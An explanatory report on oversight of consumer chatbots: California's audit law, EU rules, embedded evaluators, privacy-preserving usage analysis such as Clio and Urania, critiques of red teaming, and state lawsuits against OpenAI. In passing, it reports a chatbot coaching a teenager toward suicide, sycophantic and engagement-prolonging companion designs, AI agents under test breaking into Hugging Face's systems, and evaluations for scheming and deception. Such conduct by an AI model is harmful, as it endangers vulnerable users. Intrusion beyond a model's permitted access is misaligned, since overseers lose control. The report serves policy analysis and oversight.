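On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires audits by law. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after what the California State Senate described in a press release as coaching by ChatGPT. The law applies to companion chatbots, but Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too. Coverage depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, regardless of how its maker advertises it.

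From July 1, 2027, a company that lets children use such a chatbot must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination, according to the enacted text reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters (2026). The company must take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds, and if it relies only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. It does the assessment itself and need not publish it, although it must publish a general child safety policy.

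Chatbots already available need their first independent audit by January 1, 2029, and those launched after that date need one before release. Further audits follow every two years. A company must also commission an audit before any substantial change that increases the risk to children, but the company decides through its own risk assessment whether a change does so. A company that underestimates the risk could therefore avoid the extra audit that might have caught the mistake.

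Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The exemption spares small firms a large expense, but it probably also covers the makers of most specialist companion apps.

#### Who may audit, and who sees the report

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors. Ramos reports that Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law. AB 1405 should take effect on January 1, 2027. If it does, the version of Adam's Law that applies will leave the detailed rules on independence to AB 1405. That version also omits a requirement, included in the other version and the bill's official summary, that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

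CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists rules for auditors. They may accept reasonable payment from the company they audit, but may not have other interests that would compromise their independence. They also may not judge their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who worked at the company on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months can't join the audit team. The report must state what the auditors could not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead.

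California has until January 1, 2029 to open its register of auditors, which is also the deadline for the first audits. AB 1405's independence rules bind registered auditors, so if the register doesn't open until that date, audits finished in 2028 would appear to fall only under the general requirement in Adam's Law for an "independent third-party auditor".

The public will see only a high-level summary, which the company must post on its website within 90 days of receiving the report. The state's Attorney General gets a fuller summary, also written by the company, and can demand the report itself "for cause", with trade secrets removed. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it to enforce the law. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters also reproduces, would have sent every audit report to the Attorney General and required an annual public report on the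 audits.

Adam's Law gives auditors a detailed standard. It lists 14 chatbot behaviours towards children that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and discouraging breaks. But the audit is mainly about governance. Auditors report on whether the company has suitable policies and has followed them. They have a right to the documents they reasonably need, though the company can make them read these on its premises. They must describe how the company tested its safeguards, but the law does not require them to use the chatbot themselves. An auditor who did only the minimum could therefore approve a company's policies and its compliance with them even if its product fails the simulated-user test above. The law gives outsiders who run such tests a way to report incidents to the company, but no safe harbour.

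### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits, but only of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The company pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the company can't keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Auditors have a right of access to the relevant data and premises. If their opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will act on their recommendations or why it won't. It must then publish the audit report, with confidential material removed, which gives the public more information than a summary written by a Californian company will.

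Chatbots fit poorly into this law. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, but most conversations with a chatbot are private. ChatGPT's search feature comes closer to being a search engine, and OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. That is well over the threshold, but OpenAI must have ChatGPT audited only if the Commission designates it. In late 2025 the Commission said it was still assessing the figures. A designation might also cover only the search feature and leave out the conversations that worry parents most.

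A chatbot built into a designated platform, such as Grok on X, is covered by that platform's duties. But the Act does not require an audit of a separate companion app with two million European users, however risky the app is.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading developers have voluntarily given outsiders far more access than an ordinary account provides. In October 2026 Anthropic brought in a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic hopes that evaluators who have seen the evidence can give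 the public trustworthy conclusions.

METR is well placed to be independent. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can require redactions.

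METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had taken place and describe the important ones. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers know that an informed outsider disagreed with the company, but they can't check most of the reasons.

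Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less independent. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and admits that no standards yet exist for evaluators' access or reporting. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Whether Accenture does depends on how much of its evaluation business comes from Anthropic.

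OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Little of this work is aimed at consumer harms. METR's two reports on Anthropic concern the automation of AI research and the catastrophic risks that could follow. For the outside tests of GPT-5 it arranged in 2025, OpenAI listed long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory biology and cyberattacks. Among the new assessors, Apollo Research is best known for studying whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire for examining how models work internally. Transluce builds tools for finding unwanted behaviour, which could be used to study how a chatbot talks to someone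 in crisis. Accenture's work for Anthropic includes red teaming and tests of safeguards, which could also cover such conversations, but Anthropic expects the firm to draw mainly on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. None of these organisations specialises in child safety or mental health. The testers who do, such as the Youth AI Safety Institute, examined ChatGPT for Teens through accounts that anyone could have opened.

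## The case for studying conversations without reading them

The testers who examined ChatGPT for Teens had to guess what teenagers would type, but OpenAI has records of what they typed. A company's records can therefore show problems that no tester thought to look for.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Clio*, which describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude. They still want tests before release, but they also want to find what the tests left out so that testers can add it to the next round. Clio, a form of aggregate usage analysis, gives analysts a written description of each group of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

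The system has produced some findings that would have been hard to guess. It showed that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests from people for help with their own CVs. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies with the system. According to Anthropic (2026), a Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, often legal or financial ones. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves.

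The other ways of learning about real use have serious drawbacks. Staff who read even a sample of conversations may find the content distressing. People who answer surveys misremember what they did. Public collections of chats attract unusual users. WildChat, whose creators collected conversations by offering free access to a chatbot, contains many requests for help writing prompts for an image generator.

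Cost is not much of an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could analyse 100,000 conversations for about $49.

### One conversation's path through Clio

Anthropic renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Its main stages are still those described in the 2024 paper, and an invented conversation can show how they work.

Tom Hale, who lives in a small Devon village, tells Claude that he has talked to it every night since his wife Ruth died in March. He asks for help with a message telling his daughter that he won't be coming for Christmas.

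Claude first rereads the conversation to answer a fixed set of questions about it. Tamkin and colleagues call the answers facets. A simple program can supply some of them, such as the number of messages. Others need a language model, such as the answer to "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The instructions limit that answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and all other proper nouns. For Tom's conversation, the answer is "to write a message declining a family invitation". It leaves out the names Tom, Ruth and Devon. It also leaves out the nightly habit, because the question covers only his request, so an analyst interested in loneliness would have to ask a different one.

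Clio then groups the answers by meaning. It converts each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means starts with a chosen number of central points and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Tom's request ends up near those of people who want to get out of weddings and reunions. There can be thousands of groups. Anthropic keeps the exact number secret because abusers could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own group.

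Next, Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The minimum number of accounts is necessary because one person can write hundreds of similar messages. Suppose Tom's group has 900 conversations from 850 accounts, which is enough for Clio to keep it. Anthropic now also merges some groups that are too small to keep separately.

Claude then writes a two-sentence description of each remaining group and a name of at most ten words, such as "Write messages declining family and social invitations". It sees 50 of the short answers from inside the group and 50 from just outside, which helps it identify what makes the group distinctive. It also arranges the groups under broader headings so that an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and work down.

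Finally, Claude audits the descriptions. It scores each from 1, for text that could identify a person, to 5, for text that identifies nobody. A score of 3 means the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people. Clio removes descriptions that contain private information, including information about small groups. If Tom's village had 100 inhabitants, naming it would count as a breach even if the description didn't mention Tom.

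The analyst sees the group's name, description and size, and can compare it with other groups by language or conversation length. The analyst cannot trace any of this to Tom. But when Anthropic uses the system to enforce its rules, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Tom's privacy therefore depends partly on why Anthropic runs the analysis.

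### How Clio performed in its tests

To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations with known topics, in 15 languages and across 20 broad categories such as financial planning. Clio sorted the conversations into small groups without help and then assigned each group to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

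The result shows that summarising and grouping preserve the broad topic of most conversations. The researchers supplied the 20 categories for the final step, so the result doesn't show that Clio would have found them unaided. Chats written by Claude may also be easier for Claude to summarise than the rambling conversations of real people.

Clio's accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 invented chats about the subjects that matter most to a safety team, such as making illegal drugs and dangerous home surgery. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material and partly to overlapping categories.

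Staff also checked 200 of Clio's summaries of real conversations. They judged 96% accurate, but found that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude's website and app cover several topics, although each goes into only one group. Tom's conversation would be easy to misjudge for this reason, because it is about both a Christmas invitation and a bereaved man's reliance on a chatbot.

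Anthropic also warns in the appendix that the published accuracy figures apply only to questions about topics. The 2024 tests did not cover questions about how a user felt or how Claude behaved, which a researcher would need to study emotional dependence or bad advice. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong even in a good one, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Claude's descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they were, and may turn ordinary legal guidance into "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers not to use these descriptions to measure how common a harm is. It also acknowledges that misleading groups are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind them.

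To check privacy, the researchers had a model score 5,000 real conversations, their summaries and the final group descriptions on the same five-point scale, where a score of 1 or 2 meant the text contained private information. About 10% of the conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. None of the group descriptions scored below 4. The researchers also tested the scoring model on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained fictional private details they had planted, and it classified 98% correctly.

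### Why these results are not a guarantee

The privacy check is good evidence that Clio's protections worked on those conversations with those models, but it can't show that they will always work. Claude might correctly omit names a thousand times and then miss one written in an unusual way, and the Claude model that checks the description might miss it for the same reason. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that both steps could fail together. They did not offer a mathematical guarantee because it is hard to apply one to free text, which can reveal a person in many ways. For example, "a lighthouse keeper's widower" contains no name but might describe only one man.

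Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google object in *URANIA* that this kind of protection depends on how a particular language model behaves, and that a later version may behave differently. Anthropic would then have to repeat its tests with each new model. Liu and colleagues wanted a system that would protect users even if the language model ignored its instructions. Outside researchers have since audited and attacked Anthropic's system.

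### What differential privacy promises

Their solution relies on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. In Liu and colleagues' version, the unit of data is one conversation. A procedure is differentially private if it satisfies this inequality:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

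- M is the procedure that turns conversations into a published result, including any random noise it adds.
- D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ only in that one includes Tom's conversation and the other does not.
- S is any set of possible results, such as "the published count is above 50", and ∈ means "is in".
- Pr is the probability of what is in the brackets, and e is the constant 2.718.
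- ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller value gives stronger protection.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which should be close to zero.

The inequality must hold for every possible S and every pair of such datasets, whichever contains the extra conversation. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is zero and a result has a 10% chance of appearing without Tom's conversation. Adding the conversation can raise that chance to at most 11.1%, so anyone who sees the result learns very little about whether his conversation was there. With ε at 1, the chance could rise to 27%. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, describes the bound as limiting how well anyone can tell the two datasets apart. The limit applies however clever the attacker is and whatever else they know about Tom.

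### Adding noise to 10,000 and to 3

The usual way to meet this standard is to add random noise to a count before publishing it. Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built, draws the noise for its counts from the discrete Laplace distribution. If one conversation can change a count by at most one, the probability that the noise equals a whole number x is:

Pr[noise = x] = (1 − e^−ε) ÷ (1 + e^−ε) × e^(−ε|x|)

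With ε at 0.1, zero is the most likely value, at about 5%, and each step away from zero is about 10% less likely than the one before. Removing Tom's conversation lowers the true count by one, which changes the probability of any particular published number by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, as the inequality requires.

The noise falls between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. If people ask for help with a CV in 10,000 of the sampled conversations, the published figure will usually lie between 9,970 and 10,030, an error of no more than 0.3%. But if the chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking prescribed medicine in only 3 conversations, the published figure will usually lie between −27 and 33, and readers won't be able to tell whether there were any such conversations.

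A company would normally withhold such a small count. If it publishes only noisy counts of 50 or more, the group of 3 has about a 0.5% chance of appearing, while the group of 10,000 is practically certain to appear. This method hides small groups whether they are trivial or dangerous. That weakens the case for usage analysis, because a harm that nobody expected may well be rare when it first appears.

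With 100 times as many conversations, the 3 would become about 300 and easily pass the threshold, because the noise stays the same size. A company with a billion users can therefore detect much rarer problems than a small one can at the same level of privacy.

### Urania: a description written from noisy keywords

Urania follows Clio's general plan but adds noise wherever information from a conversation could reach the final description. It converts conversations into embeddings and uses a noisy form of k-means to choose the center of each group. It then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that appear too small.

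The largest change is in how it describes a group. A language model reads a sample of the group's conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each one from a prepared list of about 200. Software counts how often the model chose each keyword, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. In a separate request, the model writes a title and description from those keywords without seeing any conversations. Tom's group might yield "family", "message" and "etiquette". Even if the model ignored its privacy instructions, it could not reveal the name of his village, because it would have only those three words to work from.

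*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) explains the two rules that make this work. First, further processing of a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the original data, so anything the model writes from the noisy keywords alone keeps the same guarantee. Second, privacy budgets add up, so two steps with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2.

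The prepared list could expose an unusual word, so Urania can also use noise to choose which words go on it. With up to five words from each conversation, an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, its formula gives a cutoff of 66, so a word must come from about 66 conversations to have an even chance of making the list.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They also built a simplified version of Clio and measured how many of the topics it found also appeared in Urania's descriptions. Each total below is the sum of the budgets for clustering and keywords, plus 1 for group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

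| Liu and colleagues' name for the setting | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

With no noise, Urania preserved 91%. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues blame much of the loss on the noisy clustering, which placed some central points so far from any conversation that no conversations were assigned to them.

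The guarantees were also weaker than the labels suggest. An ε of 5 allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a conversation in the data as without it, and an ε of 17 allows a factor of about 24 million. The actual leakage is probably far smaller than these worst cases, but the main advantage of a formal guarantee is that it removes the need to rely on such estimates.

Some descriptions failed to capture what the conversation was about. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio labeled the exchange "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania labeled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on its keyword list. Language models comparing the two systems' descriptions still chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This preference means little because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out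 of 5 when a model scored their descriptions separately.

#### A stricter budget on two million conversations

Google has since used Urania with a much smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini, Google's chatbot, to make or edit images. The researchers sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and compared the groups on 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user asked to remove a person from a picture. They didn't look at any image or individual prompt. The combined ε for all the statistics was at most 0.04, which limits the change in any probability to about 4%, apart from any δ.

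The study suggests that a strict privacy guarantee can be practical with enough data. But it aimed to describe popular uses, such as marketing, teaching and viral trends. The researchers excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations and those that did not fit their categories, so the study does not show that Urania can find a new form of abuse.

The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If 30 of Tom's nightly chats were in a dataset analysed with an ε of 0.04, their combined bound would be 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, which allows a factor of 3.3 instead of 1.04. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) explains that a fixed guarantee for each user would require a limit on how much one person can contribute and a privacy budget that covers that person's effect on every stage. People who talk to a chatbot every day, including those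 who have come to depend on it, currently get the weakest protection.

A company can call a system differentially private whether its ε is 0.04 or 17, and whether the guarantee covers each person or only each conversation. NIST considers the technique relatively mature but says a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. It has published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy.

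### Provably Private Insights: analysis inside a sealed processor

Urania's noise protects Tom from people who read the results, but it doesn't hide his conversations from the company that stores and processes them. Google's second system, Provably Private Insights, is meant to hide individual data from Google as well.

It does so with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The processor encrypts the memory the program uses and produces a signed proof of which program is running. An outsider can then check that the program matches the code the company has published.

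Google uses the system in Recorder, a voice-recording app for its Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that the system receives some transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Suppose Tom has turned it on and records a reminder to ring Ruth's solicitor. His phone encrypts the transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which runs in its own sealed processor, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading the transcript, the phone checks that the service's code appears in a public log.

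Inside the sealed processor, a small language model called Gemma 3 4B assigns the transcript to a category, such as "reminder". Other software counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise to the totals and releases them. In an illustration from *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a presentation by the Google engineer Tandon, the system releases totals for reminders and business meetings but withholds the total for a rare category, encounters with aliens.

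An analyst can ask the model any question, even one written to single out Tom, without exposing him, because the system adds the noise after the model has answered. Unlike Clio, which depends on Claude following its privacy instructions, this system does not need to give the model any.

The published Recorder results used an ε of 1, which Lagzdin and Ramage describe as a guarantee for each user. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, say the system treats each upload separately. The two descriptions agree only if a phone uploads no more than once in the period the guarantee covers. Google planned to let the system combine a person's uploads before applying the limit.

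#### What the sealed system gives up

The sealed system uses a model with about 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so it is more likely to misread a transcript than a leading model would be. Tandon reports that the system runs on ordinary processors, handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch and has difficulty running models of more than 20 billion parameters. Google hopes to move the work to faster chips with similar protection.

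The software also loses data by trimming large contributions. It must limit how much one upload can affect a total so that it can calculate how much noise to add. It can set this limit automatically, aiming for a level that 83% of uploads don't exceed. Totals that depend on a few very heavy users will therefore be too low.

Separate totals also can't show how two things are related. A company might learn how many users were under 18 and how many received poor advice about eating, but not whether the under-18s received more of it. To address this, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing an artificial table that preserves relationships found in the data but whose rows don't describe real people. The method also uses a model to suggest categories that the noise may have hidden. On WildChat, its answers to factual questions were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate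 than those from the best alternative tested.

The word "provably" applies to the code and the noise, but the protection also depends on hardware. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's maker is not working with Google to defeat the hardware's protections. They don't claim to protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of an encrypted upload or the time a program takes to process it. Google also limits how long it keeps uploads, but outsiders can't verify that it follows this limit.

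### Leaving the data on the phone

Companies can also do more of the analysis on users' own devices, which is called federated analytics. Each device processes its own data and sends only a small report, such as a 1 if a feature failed that day and a 0 if it didn't.

The phone can add noise to the report before sending it, so the company never receives the true answer. This requires little trust in the company but makes the total much less accurate. When ε is 1, adding noise once to the total produces a typical error (standard deviation) of about 1.4, compared with about 136 if 10,000 phones each add their own.

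Secure aggregation avoids most of this loss by revealing only the sum. Suppose three phones hold the values 1, 0 and 1. They agree on secret numbers that cancel out, say 7, −9 and 2, and add them to their values. The company receives 8, −9 and 3. It can't work out a phone's value from the number that phone sent, but the three numbers add up to 2, the correct total. Earlier versions required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a new Google method in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which includes noise. Individual reports stay encrypted even inside the trusted execution environment where the calculation takes place. This is useful because, as Gascón and Raykova acknowledge, researchers regularly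 find new weaknesses in the hardware.

Google is applying the method to SafetyCore, a service on phones with Android 9 or later that helps protect users from unwanted content. The content stays on the phone, and Google receives combined measurements of how well the detection software works. These could show that warnings have become less accurate after an update. They may be much less useful for finding harmful pictures that the software missed, since the phone might have no data to send about them.

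The table compares the methods when they work as intended. For Clio, it describes research use, not enforcement.

| Approach | What it hides | From whom | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio (Anthropic Insights) | Conversations and identifying details | Analysts and outside researchers, but not the few staff authorised to see the raw data | Claude leaves out private details, or a later check catches them |
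| Urania | The effect of any one conversation on the results | Anyone who reads the results, but not the company's own systems | The software applies the noise correctly and ε is small |
| Provably Private Insights | Individual uploads, and their effect on the totals | Google and anyone who reads the totals | The processor's seal holds and its maker does not collude with Google |
| Noise added on the phone | Each person's true answer | Everyone, including the company | The phone's software adds the noise as promised |
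| Google's new secure aggregation | Individual reports | Google, even if the processor's seal fails | The encryption is sound and the committees of phones protect the key |

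## The case for legal duties instead of reliance on testing

Noise and encryption can stop a company from reading Tom's conversations, but they don't oblige it to act on what the totals show. Red teaming and most audits have the same weakness, because the company usually decides what to do about a fault, whoever finds it. Sceptics think the public should not have to depend on that decision. They want laws that limit what a chatbot may do to its users, and courts that can make a company that breaks those laws pay or withdraw the product.

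### Red teaming as security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that companies and governments risk using red teaming as security theatre, a precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They criticise, for example, the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned red teaming eight times. The order described it as a structured effort to find flaws, but did not specify which flaws to look for, who besides the developer should take part or what should happen to the findings.

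Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON. Many had an aim as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped this would produce varied attacks, but some testers short of time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so more difficult subjects may have gone untested. Examples of the harmful output became public in only three cases, and no common standard set what the organisers had to report.

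The proposed remedy is a list of questions for anyone running an exercise. Before it starts, the organisers should state which version they are testing, which safeguards are switched on, which fault they are looking for and how much risk they will accept. Afterwards they should say who is responsible for each repair and how they will check that it works. A company that has published its acceptable level of risk can't quietly raise it after a bad result.

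The six cases are old, and OpenAI now publishes scores for separate categories of harm to under-18s. Feffer and colleagues also accept that companies may red-team effectively behind closed doors. They object to using a vague term to reassure regulators about every possible risk. Requiring companies to answer the questions Feffer and colleagues raise would address much of that objection, so the theatre argument supports compulsory reporting more directly than it supports liability or bans.

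### What red teaming can't settle

Friedler, Singh and colleagues at Data & Society, an American research institute, argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red teaming works well when everyone can agree that an attack has succeeded. It is easy to agree on whether a chatbot has given away a hidden credit card number, but much harder to agree on whether it treats people fairly. The researchers also warn against treating red teaming as a seal of approval, because it can assess a system only on the tests that someone ran.

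Singh and colleagues compare red teaming with the five principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They think red teaming can help with the first, which calls for safe and effective systems, but can't satisfy the other four, which cover discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

This goes a little too far on discrimination. A tester who collects a thousand classroom stories from a model can count how often the struggling pupil is called Maria, but the count doesn't determine how large a difference the law should allow. Similarly, on privacy, a red team can show that a model repeats a stranger's phone number, but it can't determine by prompting the model whether the company should have kept the number.

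The case for legal duties is strongest on redress, because repairing a fault does nothing for people the fault has already hurt. Friedler and colleagues want companies to offer a path to redress when they find a fault in a product already in use, and to have the staff and money for repairs before testing begins. They would keep red teaming alongside other tools, including outside audits and public consultation.

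### Harm that comes from the design

Lawyers and campaigners who treat chatbots as consumer products raise a different objection, that testing for bad outputs can miss the source of the harm.

Suppose a companion app's character always says it is sorry when its user leaves. A lonely man says goodnight at eleven, and the character tells him it will miss him and asks how his sister is. He stays for another hour. This happens most nights for a year, and he stops seeing his friends. A reviewer who read any one reply would probably find it kind. If the app has harmed him, the cause is the maker's decision to build a character that prolongs conversations, and an attack success rate of zero in red teaming would not rule out that harm.

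The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, applies this reasoning to ChatGPT. It describes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, as a design feature. It also objects to a memory function, introduced in 2024 and switched on by default, which it says draws people in by simulating a personal connection.

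Product liability law fits this kind of claim. In much of the United States, a court can find a design defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative. The man's lawyers could propose a character that lets people leave as that alternative. They would not need to find a forbidden sentence, but they would have to show that the design harmed him.

The Florida Attorney General cites a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on chatbots. That link alone doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely. A company could learn more by giving a random half of its users a character that says goodnight and ends the conversation, then comparing the two groups after several months. Since that experiment is also a form of testing, the argument that harm comes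 from a product's design counts against tests that score replies one at a time, but doesn't show that testing in general is useless.

### The proposed remedies

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, whether or not its tests detected the risk. It is a stronger deterrent when more victims can prove their case. Suppose a chatbot feature earns $50 million a year and seriously injures ten people, each of whom could win $8 million. If all ten win, the company loses $30 million on the feature and has a strong financial reason to remove it. If only three can prove that the feature caused their injuries, the company pays $24 million and keeps $26 million.

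Sceptics of testing also want rules that apply before anyone is hurt. An age limit avoids the argument over which replies are harmful to children, but it also takes the product away from teenagers who use it safely for homework. Limits on features are narrower. For example, California's Adam's Law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children. Florida also wants limits on data, including a ban on collecting children's information without parental consent, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, an American privacy group.

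The most demanding proposal would require companies to show that a product is safe before selling it, as drug makers must. At present, a victim or a state usually has to show that a chatbot is dangerous, and only after its release. Under the proposal, doubt about a product's safety would delay its release.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have asked courts for most of these remedies. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the suits are closer to one case than to eight independent investigations.

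The states' main charge is that OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that the company moved from one model to the next with too little safety testing, despite insiders' warnings about the dangers, and that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT is adequately tested. The harms the states list include coaching in suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of delusions.

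Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports that the states rely on consumer protection law and also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable threat to public health or safety. To prove deception under consumer protection law, a state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, which is easier than showing that a chatbot caused a particular death. The results OpenAI had from its own tests when it made its promises would therefore be important evidence.

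Texas sued OpenAI on October 23. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas, and from releasing any new model there until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed the safeguards and agreed to the release. Texas is also seeking up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer protection law.

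California sued OpenAI on November 16 over AI agents in the company's research environment. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. ChatGPT's users were not the victims, but the same legal theory could protect them. If a court holds OpenAI to its public statements about how it tests agents, it could also hold the company to statements about how it tests a teen mode.

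#### OpenAI's answer, and what is still unproven

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" which many other AI products lack. OpenAI conceded that no system can be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and asked for policies that cover the whole industry. It had earlier told NPR, after the Florida suit, that it gives the more protective version to users whose age it is unsure of (News From The States). In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a spokesperson told Boone that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson added that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, some of them independent.

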